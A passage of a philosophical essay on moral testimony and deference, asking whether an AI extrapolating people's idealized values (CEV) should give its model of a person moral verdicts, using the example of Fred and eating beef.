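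A further difficulty arises only in an extrapolation. Suppose the AI tells its model of Fred that eating cows is wrong, without saying why. If it then asks this Fred about salmon, he has no settled view, for the same reason he had none at dinner. The AI can leave him to work it out, but then it could have let him work out the question about cows too. Or it can tell him the answer for salmon, then crickets, then digital minds. If it goes on like this, the extrapolation becomes a copy of the AI's own list of verdicts.

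### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

Besides giving a verdict, the advisor can say that eating cows is wrong *because* it makes them suffer for a meal Fred could easily do without, and that the same reason applies to salmon. Fred can believe these claims on trust, as he believed the verdict. Several philosophers think that understanding why something is wrong is just knowing things like this. Reisner and Van Weelden cite Amber Riaz, who argued in 2015 that moral understanding is simply some additional moral knowledge. If that is right, a longer statement could supply anything a bare verdict leaves out.

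Hills replies that a person can know why something is wrong and still lack the abilities that come with understanding. Suppose Fred has memorized the sentence about suffering, and someone at dinner asks him whether it would be wrong to eat a cow that had died peacefully of old age in a field. Someone who understood the reason would see at once that it no longer applies, or at least that a different reason is needed. Fred may only be able to repeat his sentence. He knows why eating cows is wrong as a child may know that the sky is blue because of the way air scatters light.

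Robert Howell, another critic, objects that knowing why something is true also requires abilities. Hills replies that if knowing why requires fewer abilities than understanding why, the two still differ. If it requires just as many, it is doubtful that one person can pass on this sort of knowledge simply by telling another. She responds similarly to philosophers who think that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, since even they agree that it is hard to pass on by telling. For her, the question that matters is whether telling can supply understanding, whatever we call it.

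She also points out that luck seems to affect knowledge and understanding differently. Suppose there are ten pamphlets about beef, nine of them rubbish, and Fred happens to pick up the sound one. He works through its argument, explains it to his friends and applies it correctly to salmon. Many philosophers would deny that he knows the conclusion, because he could easily have believed one of the other nine, but he does seem to understand it.

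Sliwa, the optimist who criticized the standard examples, also criticizes Hills's list of abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, Hills's account, which consists in giving and following explanations and drawing conclusions, is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. A woman who has lived through years of humiliation may understand why it is wrong better than a philosopher who can explain it clearly, even if she explains it badly.

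This is a weakness in a list made up mostly of explanations and inferences, but it doesn't obviously make understanding easier to convey by telling. If Fred needs an ability to know right from wrong, a single verdict gives him one piece of knowledge and leaves the ability much as it was. If he needs experience, no statement can provide it, and he might have to spend some weeks working in a slaughterhouse. The ability view is more favorable to telling if asking a reliable advisor counts as exercising the ability. Then a Fred with a complete list of verdicts would know right from wrong in every case, and it would be difficult to deny that he understands.

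Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, says philosophers still dispute whether testimony can give moral understanding and whether understanding involves an ability to reason about morality. Croce argues that they should stop using claims about whether understanding can be passed on to support their favorite accounts of it. That is awkward for Hills, whose reply to views like Riaz's relies on the difficulty of passing understanding on. But we needn't settle what understanding is to deal with Fred's case. The bare verdict left him unable to say anything about salmon, and he would need something more to do so, whether that is more knowledge or something else.

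### Taking the knowledge anyway

Even if being told can't give Fred understanding, the value of understanding is not much of a reason for him to refuse a verdict, though it is a good reason not to settle for one. Before the advisor spoke, he neither knew that eating cows was wrong nor understood why. Now he knows, and he understands no less than before. He can keep thinking about why it is wrong, perhaps more easily now that he knows the right conclusion. If he had already understood, the advisor's agreement would only have made him more confident, which might stop him from later talking himself out of a correct view. *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) likewise argues that depending on moral testimony is compatible with the ideal of having moral understanding and using it.

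Hills thinks it can nonetheless be rational to decline and work the question out for oneself, because using one's understanding is a legitimate aim of inquiry in its own right, alongside gaining knowledge. People do this with crosswords and mathematical problems, where they could look up the answer and would be annoyed if anyone told them. But Fred's mistake about beef might hurt someone, unlike a wrong answer in a crossword.

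The need for practice is probably a better reason for caution. If people acquire these abilities by exercising them, Fred misses a chance to practice whenever he accepts a verdict on trust. Missing one chance hardly matters, but a complete list would leave him none, and a man who had relied on it since childhood might never have drawn a moral conclusion. The case for accepting offered knowledge is convincing for a single verdict but less so for a lifetime of them.

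A verdict can also interfere with later thinking. Because Fred believes that eating cows is wrong, he may look for reasons why it is, and a clever person can find reasons for nearly anything. If he would have found an equally satisfying case for eating cows after hearing that it was fine, his reasons are weak evidence about whether it is wrong. The AI could test for this by running two copies of the idealized Fred, giving them opposite verdicts and checking whether they still disagree after a year. If they do, and the question has a single answer, at least one of them has been rationalizing. If they agree, the verdict probably did no harm.

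Some philosophers explain the oddity of deference through understanding but don't rely on Hills's account of it. Callahan (2018) proposed a revised conception of understanding and argued that it explains the trouble with moral deference better than traditional conceptions do. Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, replies that Callahan's explanation doesn't succeed. On any of these views, Fred may gain knowledge from the advisor and still be worse placed than someone who sees the matter for herself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues, against these views, that testimony can give understanding when speaker and hearer cooperate.

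### Gillian's e-readers and her pill

Gillian then meets an islander. Her only low-risk way to escape is to shoot him with the ship's harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm. She wants to do what is right but has no time to think. Reisner and Van Weelden let her take one of three e-readers ashore. Two hold the beliefs of different moral experts. The third holds the beliefs she would reach from her own deepest moral views if she had more time to deliberate.

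The third e-reader is only a container for a pill that would speed up her moral reasoning enough for her to reach those same beliefs in time. In the story, the experts are more likely to be right than she would be with the pill, and she is more likely to be right with the pill than without it. Pessimists would presumably let her take the pill, since it involves no deference, but object to an e-reader that displayed exactly the same beliefs.

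Reisner and Van Weelden think that she should take an expert's e-reader and that Hills's view has an odd consequence. Understanding a moral truth requires believing it, so a rule of valuing understanding while refusing the best available guide to the truth makes people less likely to have the true beliefs that understanding requires. To defend the rule, a pessimist would have to show that a small gain in understanding outweighs a larger loss of true beliefs.

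The oddity may be less than it looks, because Gillian would still get many true beliefs from the pill, and she would understand a lot of them. She faces a trade, and some invented numbers make its terms clearer. Suppose she has 100 moral questions to answer. With an expert's e-reader she gets 95 right and understands none of the answers. With the pill she gets 75 right and understands 65. Count each true belief as worth 1, let understanding it add *u*, and let each false belief cost *c*. The pill is better if

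75 + 65*u* − 25*c* > 95 − 5*c*, that is, if *u* > (20 + 20*c*) / 65.

If a false belief has no negative value, understanding has to add only about 0.31 to the value of a true belief for the pill to be the better choice. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, understanding has to add about 0.62. If a false belief is five times as bad, which is not unreasonable when the question is whether to fire a harpoon at someone, understanding has to add about 1.85, making it worth nearly twice as much as the true belief itself. Hills could comfortably accept the smaller figures, but the largest is hard to accept on behalf of the islander.

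Reisner and Van Weelden draw a more general conclusion, that pessimists about moral deference who accept moral truths and recognizable experts must allow moral reasons for belief that go against the evidence. This is a larger commitment than most pessimists admit to. Many philosophers hold that only evidence for a claim can be a reason to believe it. On that view, anyone who grants that there are moral truths and that we can identify moral experts has a reason to believe what an expert says, because her word is good evidence. The value of making up one's own mind isn't evidence for or against what she says, so it can't count against believing her. Reisner and Van Weelden don't object to moral reasons for belief, but they think such reasons give only some support to not deferring, and that there is usually more to be said for deferring.

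Some practical reasons for belief don't conflict with the evidence. The paper adapts an example from Gilbert Harman in which a man called Larry will survive his illness if and only if he believes that he will. Whichever belief he forms will be true, so he can choose the one that saves his life without losing any accuracy.

On a response-dependent view, an idealized Fred who always defers is in much the same position. Whichever verdict he hears about cows will come true. Evidence can't favor one verdict over the other, so whoever picks the verdict can choose it for other reasons, such as liking beef. Larry's case is harmless because everyone agrees that he should live, but the verdict about cows could be chosen without anyone considering their interests.

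### "Knew more" or "thought faster"

In the story, the experts are more reliable than Gillian would be after taking her pill, which makes sense only if moral truth doesn't depend on where her own deliberation would lead. If the right answer for her is the one she would reach with enough time, then the pill gives her that answer and an expert's e-reader can at best approximate it. A moral realist has no reason to think the right answer depends on her deliberation in this way, and may say that Gillian's deepest views are wrong and that faster reasoning will only bring her to the wrong answer sooner.

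The pill is also close to what Yudkowsky means by "thought faster", because it gives Gillian no new information but lets her reason further from what she already knows. An expert's e-reader belongs under "knew more", if it belongs anywhere in Yudkowsky's proposal. In the ordinary sense, someone who accepts a true verdict from a source he rightly trusts knows more than he did. So a person can know more without understanding why the verdict is true, unless knowing a moral truth requires grasping the reasons for it, which Hills herself finds implausible.

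Two of her six abilities are abilities to draw a moral conclusion from a reason, which looks like thinking. The idealized Fred already has the facts about cows and salmon, so if he still can't get from suffering to a verdict, he lacks something other than a further fact. It also seems a mistake to read "knew more" as covering every moral verdict, because "thought faster" would then add nothing on any moral question. Yudkowsky plainly expects it to add something, since he says the extrapolation passes through moral argument.

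Thinking faster isn't quite the right improvement either, because a man who gives no weight to animal pain would still conclude that crickets don't matter. The experience that Sliwa emphasizes and the practice that Hills thinks people need seem closer to what Yudkowsky calls having "grown up farther together". Arbital's list of improvements leaves more room for understanding, since it includes considering more arguments, and someone who considers an argument properly comes much closer to understanding its conclusion.

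This reading works well if Fred would eventually see for himself what is wrong with a slaughterhouse, but badly if he resembles Peter in the housing cooperative and might think for fifty years in good company without seeing it. The advisor's verdict may then be his only way to know more about the matter, and he would accept it without understanding the reasons for it, much as Peter could have accepted the women's verdict. Yudkowsky's four phrases don't settle whether the AI should tell him.

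## Whether a verdict taken on trust becomes the person's own want

Suppose the AI tells the idealized Fred that eating cows is wrong, and he believes it. CEV acts on what people would want, and the new belief may not have changed what he wants. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, gives the example of someone who learns from a knowledgeable friend that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. She may rightly believe it and still not want to hear it.

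### From the belief to the want

Fred's belief could change what he wants in two ways. He may have a conscience, meaning a general desire to do whatever is right, so that once he believes eating cows is wrong, he wants to avoid eating them. Or the belief may lead him to care about the cows themselves. He starts to notice them in the fields, thinks about what happens to them, and wants no part in it.

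A toy model shows how these differ. Say that Fred gives up beef if

*pr* + *c* > *b*

where *p* is the probability he gives to the claim that eating cows is wrong, *r* is how much he cares about avoiding wrongdoing, *c* is how much he cares about cows for their own sake, and *b* is how much he enjoys beef. Let *b* be 1, *r* be 2 and *c* be 0. At his original probability of 0.3, the left side is 0.6 and he keeps eating beef. After he hears the verdict from an advisor he fully trusts, *p* is 0.89, the left side is 1.78, and he gives it up. If *r* were only 1, he would believe the verdict and go on eating.

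Suppose the advisor admits to a mistake and withdraws the verdict. If Fred's conscience alone moved him, he goes back to 0.6 and to his steak. If *c* had already risen to 1.2, he doesn't. An AI could test this on its model of Fred by removing the verdict and checking whether the want remains. On Howell's definition, a person defers only while someone else's belief sustains his own. Howell doubts that a belief could be fully integrated with a person's feelings, motives and other values and still depend on someone else's word. So if Fred's want would survive the withdrawal, he has probably stopped deferring.

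If Fred still cares about cows after the verdict is withdrawn, that doesn't prove he would have come to care about them without it. If he had heard that eating cows was fine, he might have spent the year learning to cook brisket and become just as attached to that. Comparing him with a copy who heard the opposite verdict would help here too.

If conscience is Fred's only motive, his want contains nothing about cows. He wants to do what is right, and the AI has filled in the rest, which would have been different if its verdict had been different. In effect he has told the AI to do whatever is right, which is the simpler goal that Bostrom considered alongside CEV. Simulating Fred has added only his permission. That permission may still be worth having, because many people want the right thing to happen even when they don't know what it is, and an AI that ignored this would leave out one of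 their wishes.

### Whether conscience is a fetish

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that when a good person changes her mind about a moral question, her motives reliably change too. He imagined someone who means to vote for a libertarian party, loses an argument about it, and then wants to vote for the social democrats. Philosophers who deny that moral beliefs can move people on their own have to explain the change by a standing desire to do what is right. Smith objected that good people care directly about honesty, fairness, and the welfare of their children and friends. Someone who cared about these things only because it was right to would be making a fetish of morality, and a girl whose father played with her only because fathers ought to could reasonably complain.

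Smith argues that a rational person who comes to believe that something is desirable will come to desire it, without deriving this from any other desire. Fred might then get an underived desire not to eat cows from the advisor's word alone. This desire would be odd, because he would have it without being concerned about any cow.

Smith's charge of fetishism is strongest against someone who has a conscience but no particular concerns. Most people have both, and conscience can move them to act when those concerns fail. Howell quotes Kant's example of a man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, but who still helps them out of duty. It would be harsh to call him a fetishist. Conscience can also produce particular concerns, as when someone gives up beef because he thinks he ought to and a year later finds that he cares about the animals.

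I think Fred's case provides a better reply. When he first wondered whether eating cows was wrong, he didn't know whether cows mattered, so concern for them can't fully explain why he asked. He asked because he wanted to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turned out to involve. Someone without this desire would have little reason to consult an advisor about anything he didn't already care about.

The charge of fetishism is about what good people are like, and it has little force against the idealized Fred. It leaves only the practical difficulty that a conscience by itself gives the AI no information about cows.

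### Credit for doing right

Philosophers say that an act has moral worth when the person deserves credit for doing it for the right reasons. Students who avoid cheating only because they would get caught do the right thing but deserve no credit for it. A deferential act may seem to lack moral worth too. Fred, for example, gives up beef because an advisor told him to.

Howell thinks this confuses the reason for a belief with the reason for an act. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said that lying is wrong, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. The priest's word explains how Sally knows this, but it isn't her reason for telling the truth. Howell concludes that she acts for the right reason.

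Whether he is correct depends on which reasons are the right ones. If acting from duty is enough, as it was for Kant, then Sally and Fred both deserve full credit. Other philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, think that the person must respond to whatever makes the act right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. On this view, if Fred gives up beef because it is wrong but has no idea why it is wrong, he deserves little credit. McGrath gives a similar explanation of why deference seems odd.

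But suppose Fred has minded about the suffering of cows for years and couldn't decide whether it outweighed his own enjoyment and his neighbors' livelihoods. If the advisor tells him that it does, and he gives up beef for the cows' sake, he seems to deserve credit on either view, because the advisor only told him how his reasons balanced. Howell calls this *derivative* deference. The advisor applies values that the person already has, as a priest might for a parishioner torn between honesty and honoring her parents. In *foundational* deference, the person accepts a value he didn't have before. If Fred had never given animal pain any weight, he would be deferring in this way, and he would deserve credit only if acting from duty is enough.

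The objection from moral worth doesn't apply to the extrapolation. The idealized Fred performs no acts, so he has nothing to get credit for, and the living Fred neither earns nor loses credit if the AI closes a slaughterhouse on his behalf. The difference between derivative and foundational deference still matters, because it affects whether the resulting want is Fred's.

### Google Morals

Howell's title refers to an imaginary app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it even if we knew it was reliable. He looks for the fault in the person rather than in the act of deferring, because people ought to defer in many situations.

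His explanation uses a roughly Aristotelian account of virtue. A generous person reliably gives, feels glad to give, and has beliefs about when to give, and these dispositions support one another. A belief from the app stands apart from all this, which can go wrong in several ways:

- It may be a sign that something was already missing. Someone who doesn't know the way from New York to Boston lacks a piece of information, but someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings that would have told him.
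- It doesn't bring the feelings with it. A psychopath could learn from the app that causing suffering is wrong and remain indifferent to suffering.
- It may not bring the motive either. A person could learn that he ought to give away much of his money and feel no inclination to do it.
- He may not notice when it conflicts with his other beliefs, because he doesn't know what supports it.

Other philosophers explain what is wrong with deference in terms of a person's character. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, bases his case on the role of knowledge and understanding in virtue. He is replying to Lillehammer (2014), whose *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* denies that moral testimony poses any distinctive puzzle. Crisp claims only that relying on testimony is bad in one respect, and that it may still be the best thing to do overall. Fileva objects that falling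 short of perfect virtue doesn't make a way of forming beliefs inappropriate. People often judge by gut feelings they can't explain, which a perfectly wise person wouldn't do, and hardly anyone criticizes them for it. Sreenivasen (2023) argues that deference is in several respects easier to defend when the question concerns the virtues than when it concerns morality in general.

Guy Fletcher's account (2016) concentrates on feeling. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick 2024) quotes his example, in which you meet a friend on your way to a boxing match. She tells you which street the stadium is on, and you believe her. Then she tells you that watching boxing is morally wrong, and you believe that too and go back to your hotel. Believing her about the street seems fine, but something seems to be missing when you give up the match. On accounts like Fletcher's, you lack an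 emotional response to whatever is wrong with boxing. Enoch, though an optimist, has suggested a similar explanation. Fileva replies that people can properly judge a calamity in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distraught. That seems right about single judgements, but we would worry about someone who never felt anything about any of them.

### A flawed character and a flawed source of guidance

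Howell, Crisp and Fletcher are criticizing a person, whereas the idealized Fred's job is to guide an AI that will act on behalf of the living Fred. A good person can be a bad guide, or the other way round, as four of Howell's characters illustrate. Gary wants to do right but doesn't trust his own intuitions, so he looks everything up on an app called Google Morals. Urkel understands ethical theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, and gets his basic judgements from the app. Alastair has strong intuitions and a carefully worked-out theory that contains a subtle mistake. Ursula reliably feels and does the right thing but can't explain why.

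The second column of the table is Howell's view, and the other two apply the question about guidance to his characters.

| | Character | As a guide, if there are independent moral facts | As a guide, if morality depends on what the person would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary | Troubling, though he is conscientious | As good as the app, and adds nothing to it | Poor, because he repeats the app |
| Urkel | Seriously deficient | Good, if the app is right about the basics | Poor, because his basic values come from the app |
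| Alastair | Has a virtue that people who defer lack | Misleading where his theory goes wrong | Good, unless more thought would expose his mistake |
| Ursula | Admirable, but could be better | Good | Good |

Gary is a worse character than Alastair. If there are independent moral facts, Gary is still the better guide. If moral facts depend on what the person would want, Alastair is both the better character and the better guide.

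Most objections from virtue therefore lose their force in an extrapolation. If we want only guidance from the idealized Fred, it doesn't matter that he feels nothing when he thinks of a slaughterhouse, unless the living Fred wishes he were someone who felt something.

But two of the flaws Howell describes in a deferrer are also flaws in a guide. If the belief about cows brings neither feeling nor motive, the idealized Fred may have no new want for the AI to act on. The AI could give its model of Fred the missing feelings, but then it would be writing his wants directly, and reading them afterwards would be pointless. And if Fred can't see how his belief about cows bears on his other beliefs, his wants may conflict. He might want to close the slaughterhouse and expand the salmon farm without knowing whether these wishes are consistent.

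Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, objects to repeated deference rather than to single cases. She argues that a person who keeps deferring replaces their own practical deliberation with other people's conclusions, and so neither exercises nor develops their capacity for it. The idealized Fred has little need to develop this capacity, but failing to exercise it matters more for him than for anyone else, because the AI is simulating him to find out where his deliberation leads.

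### Whose choice it is

Fileva discusses another explanation, which she traces to Julia Driver (2006), that deferring about morality conflicts with autonomy. She distinguishes two things this could mean. A private who obeys an order he believes is wrong still judges for himself but doesn't act on his judgement. Someone who believes whatever his commander says about right and wrong has also given up judging for himself, which is the loss that moral deference threatens.

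The usual reply is that a person who defers still chooses whom to trust. Howell adds that the person remains free to act on the belief or ignore it. Fileva points out that people who follow their own unexplained intuitions exercise no more autonomy than people who defer, and nobody objects to their doing so. These replies are fairly convincing about the living Fred and his aunt, but less so about the idealized Fred if the AI inserts the verdict, because he hasn't chosen an advisor. The AI could lessen this problem by first asking its model of Fred whether he wants its opinion and who else he would like to hear from.

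Even then, the living Fred has made no such choice. Suppose the AI bans beef because idealized people, Fred among them, believed what it told them. The living Fred can no longer buy a steak, though he has deferred to nobody. He could object to the ban however the AI had arrived at it. But if the idealized Fred had reached the verdict himself, the AI could at least tell the living Fred that his own thinking would have led him to support the ban. If the AI supplied the verdict, it could say only that he would have supported the ban after believing the AI. Concern for autonomy is therefore still a serious objection when the idealized self never acts, because it protects the person who has to live with the result.

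### Being true to oneself

Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, criticizes the earlier explanations and proposes a new one. As Brick describes it, we are uneasy about moral deference because we are attached to an ideal of personal authenticity, the ideal behind advice like "be true to yourself". A belief about where the stadium is has little to do with who you are, so you lose nothing by getting it from a friend. Moral convictions seem closer to the self, so taking one from someone else seems inauthentic.

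Brick tested this on Americans recruited online. In the first study, 451 of them read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realizes that it raises moral issues. In one version a trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she thinks it through and agrees. In the other she asks the friend instead of thinking further, believes the answer, and becomes a vegetarian. On a five-point scale, people's feelings about Eleanor averaged 3.60 when she thought for herself and 2.86 when she deferred. Their agreement that she was being true to herself averaged 3.82 and 2.50, respectively. After adjusting for people's own views about meat, Brick found that ratings of authenticity accounted for 0.53 of a 0.72-point difference in feelings.

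A second study, with about 900 people and a seven-point scale, added versions in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat well. People felt the same about her whether she took her friend's advice about a searing pan or looked into it herself, with an average of 4.94 in both cases. They still rated deferring about the pan as less true to herself, by 0.75 points, and the gap was 1.5 points when she deferred about whether eating meat is wrong.

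The results fit Mogensen's explanation but don't establish it. Brick varied whether Eleanor deferred but didn't separately vary how authentic she seemed, so people who disliked what she did may have marked her down on both scales. Also, the moral version says Eleanor asks about the morality of meat "rather than thinking further", and the cooking version has no such phrase, so some people may have disliked her laziness more than her deference.

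Even if our attachment to authenticity explains the unease about moral deference, Mogensen doubts that it justifies it. According to Brick, Mogensen thinks this attachment can't withstand serious philosophical scrutiny, so tracing the unease to it would support the optimists. Fileva also gives authenticity little weight, because moral considerations easily override it. If deferring made Fred more likely to avoid a serious wrong, it would be self-indulgent of him to refuse because he wanted his convictions to be his own.

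That is a good argument about the living Fred, but in an extrapolation authenticity is more than an ideal he might indulge, because the AI is trying to find out what he would want. A polling company that told people what to answer before asking for their opinions would get useless results, even if the answer was right and having one's own opinions had no value. Someone could share all of Mogensen's doubts and still object to the inserted verdict for this reason.

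The objection is weaker when the deference is derivative. If Fred already cares about animal pain and the AI only works out what this implies, it has sped up his thinking without changing his values. The objection is strongest when the AI gives him a value he had no trace of. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because Fred's existing values are often vague on the point at issue. He may care about animal pain to some degree, for example, but rely on the AI's verdict to decide how much.

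### Choosing among possible Freds

This assumes that there is a definite fact about what Fred would want, which a verdict might distort. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts this. If people had a fixed list of values in their heads, we could improve their knowledge and check that the list hadn't changed. But human values are tangled, and the idealization is supposed to sort them out, so we can't use its result to check that it went well.

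One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. You consider yourself an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. If your idealized self has read everything, it has read the novel. Before reading it, you would probably call the change brainwashing, and afterwards you would say the book had opened your eyes. An advisor's verdict raises the same difficulty. The Fred who has heard it will think he now knows something important, and the Fred who hasn't may think the other has accepted the AI's opinion uncritically.

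Carlsmith considers several ways to choose between such selves. We might distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, which counts against a verdict that Fred would have believed either way. But people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few of us regard that as brainwashing. We might instead ask which procedure the idealized person would endorse, but this test is too easy to pass, since someone we had brainwashed would probably endorse the brainwashing. A Fred who trusts the AI completely will likewise approve of having heard its verdict.

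We might instead ask the living Fred which procedure he favors. He may say that he wants an idealized self that listens to the AI's reasons but makes up its own mind, or that he wants to hear from anyone wiser than he is. Either answer would be a good reason to extrapolate him that way. Carlsmith worries that people can be as confused about procedure as about anything else, and that it is unclear why their views about it should have the final say. Fred might cheerfully agree to believe whatever the AI told him, then be appalled to learn that it was going to approve of slavery.

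Carlsmith concludes that a person can't just discover who he would become under ideal conditions and obey the result. At some point he has to choose, and his possible selves are advisors whom he can follow or ignore. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. The question is part of a wider disagreement about authenticity. In *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, Erler (2013) distinguishes accounts on which people create themselves from accounts on which they discover a true self, and argues that some cases require a discovery account. CEV relies on something like discovery, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to estimate a fact about each person.

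If Carlsmith is right, there is no answer to which Fred is the real one until Fred decides, and an AI that inserts a verdict decides for him. Leaving the verdict out doesn't fully avoid this, because the AI still decides which facts Fred learns first, whom he talks to and when to stop. But these choices needn't determine in advance what he concludes about cows, as an inserted verdict does if he trusts the AI.

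Even if the AI extrapolates Fred without supplying any verdict and reports that he would come to want an end to beef farming, the living Fred would still have to decide what to make of the report. Howell thinks that deferring to oneself can be as problematic as deferring to other people. If you learned that you will one day believe that abortion is wrong, it would be strange to adopt the belief now, because it wouldn't yet fit with anything else you feel or think. Similarly, Fred may believe the report and still want a steak, because he has only been told about a want he might have come to have.

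## Deferring to lower the risk of doing wrong

If Fred ignores the advisor for the sake of his own understanding, virtue or authenticity and is wrong about beef, the cows suffer for it. The best-known argument for moral deference, in Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014), starts from the risk of doing wrong.

### The argument from risk

Applied to Fred, the argument runs roughly like this:

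1. Other things being equal, Fred has a moral duty to minimize the risk that he does wrong.
2. The advisor is more likely than he is to be right about some moral question, and he knows this.
3. So he runs a lower risk of doing wrong if he follows the advisor's judgement than if he follows his own.
4. Other things are equal, because nothing he would lose by deferring makes up for the extra risk.
5. So he has a moral duty to defer.

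In *Moral Deference*, a summary of the paper, Enoch adds that deferring can be admirable as well as obligatory.

Some philosophers reject step 1 because they think that what Fred ought to do depends on what is actually wrong, whatever his doubts about morality. Their view is plausible for a planter who feels sure that slavery is fine, since his confidence doesn't excuse him, but it doesn't help someone who has doubts and wants to know what to do about them. Step 2 requires Fred to know that the advisor is the better judge, and the checks described earlier can only partly establish this. Pessimists mostly resist step 4.

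Suppose Fred faces a hundred choices, and each time he gets one wrong he wrongs a different person. If he is right 60% of the time, he wrongs about 40 people. If he follows an advisor that is right 95% of the time, he wrongs about 5. If he refuses to defer because he wants to understand these questions for himself, he wrongs about 35 more people than he would by deferring. His refusal would be much easier to defend if his mistakes harmed only him.

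This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. Fred does something seriously wrong by eating cows if eating them is wrong, but he wrongs nobody by giving up beef if it isn't. So even at his original probability of 0.3, the duty to minimize risk requires him to stop before he has asked anyone. The advisor's verdict matters more when either choice might be a serious wrong.

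In *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, Lewis (2019) discusses a case of this kind. Eric and Sarah agree that two facts matter to the morality of capital punishment: it deters some would-be murderers, and it sometimes kills innocent people. They disagree only about which matters more. Eric thinks Sarah is better at weighing such things, so he adopts her view. He has no safe option, because he may be supporting a serious wrong whichever side he takes.

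Enoch also wants to explain why deferring seems fishy, without explaining the unease away. Moral emotions respond to particular good and bad things. A person who is angry about a beating is angry at its cruelty, not at the bare fact that it is wrong. Someone else's verdict supplies only that bare fact. According to Enoch, the same unease arises with any opaque moral evidence, which indicates that an act is wrong without revealing what is wrong with it. Suppose a lamp lit up whenever Fred was about to do wrong. It would be strange for him to live by the lamp, although he wouldn't be deferring to anybody.

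### Outweighed but still there

Pessimists can accept much of this. Howell allows that a person who can't learn a moral fact for himself without great sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, since otherwise he is likely to do something impermissible. Howell claims only that it would have been better to get the same knowledge without deferring. Similarly, a man who misses lunch with a friend because he is driving an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but he still owes the friend an apology.

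Lewis defends a form of pessimism on which a mature person always has some reason not to rely on deference for her moral beliefs, even when she knows her source is reliable. But that reason can be outweighed when the stakes are high, when time is short, or when she is too biased or impaired to assess the evidence.

Sliwa, the optimist, objects that people take moral advice all the time and nobody minds. In one of her examples, a journalist called Anna is about to leave for a dangerous place. If she tells her family where she is going, they will be extremely worried, and if she dodges their questions, she may be lying. She can't decide, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. Lewis replies that it depends on what Anna does with the answer:

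- She may weigh it along with her other reasons. Then she isn't deferring in the sense that pessimists object to.
- She may act on it because the decision is urgent or important. Then she has a reason not to defer, but a stronger reason to do so.
- She may come to believe, purely on her friend's word, that she ought to tell her family, and keep this belief until something gives her a reason to drop it. Lewis finds this as troubling as the usual examples about vegetarianism.

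The reply depends on whether readers share his reaction to the last possibility, which some will find only slightly odd. He says a real counterexample would be a case of full deference that seems fine even though nothing outweighs the reason against it, and that he knows of none.

Lewis also distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which a person can start or stop doing at will. Fred could accept the advisor's verdict by giving up beef, while leaving open whether eating cows is wrong. That would satisfy the duty to minimize risk, because the cows are just as safe whether he believes the verdict or merely acts on it. So the argument from risk gives him a reason to act on the verdict but much less reason to believe it, and Lewis's pessimists worry mainly about belief.

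Some of the disagreement may therefore be only apparent. Covaci argues that the existing optimist and pessimist positions are compatible. But the best-known statements on each side are sweeping. Hills wrote in 2009 that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she added that there are probably exceptions. Enoch sees powerful reasons to defer and no powerful reasons not to. A moderate can reject both claims and hold that the balance of reasons varies from case to case. In Enoch's example of deciding whether a war is just, getting the right answer may be nearly all that matters. But if Fred is deciding whether to forgive his brother, much of what his brother wants is for Fred to have made up his own mind.

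A moderate also views the hundred choices differently from a single choice, because missed practice adds up. Fred will sometimes have to judge without the advisor, and his lack of practice could then harm other people.

### A hundred and one judges

The idealized Fred does nothing, so he can't wrong anyone. But the AI acts on what he and everyone else would want, and its mistakes could harm far more people than his. So it might seem that the argument from risk applies even more strongly, and that the AI should tell all the idealized people its verdicts.

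CEV's requirement that people's wishes agree is already a safeguard against individual error. This agreement, which Yudkowsky calls coherence, depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are as well as on how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a mild, muddled one among 60%. Even so, the arithmetic of majority voting is a good way to see how well agreement protects against error.

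Suppose 101 people judge whether eating cows is wrong, each is right with probability 0.6, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that a majority of them is right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98.

If they all follow one advisor that is right with probability 0.95, each individual becomes a far better judge, but the probability that the majority is right drops to 0.95. So advice can make the group more likely to be wrong even though it makes each person's judgment more reliable.

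The group would also look much more reliable than it was. Someone who had no view beforehand and mistook a unanimous vote for 101 independent judgements would calculate the odds that the vote was right as about 600 quadrillion to one, when they were really 19 to one. The unanimity should make him suspicious, because independent judges who are right 60% of the time would almost never all agree.

However, it is unrealistic to assume that people's mistakes are independent. Suppose that 80% of people are right on two thirds of moral questions, but only 20% are right on the remaining third, where their culture has a blind spot. Each person is still right 60% of the time on average. But the majority is almost always right about the first group of questions and almost always wrong about the second, so it is right only about 67% of the time. A single advisor who is right 95% of the time would be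 much better, provided it didn't get its opinions from the same culture.

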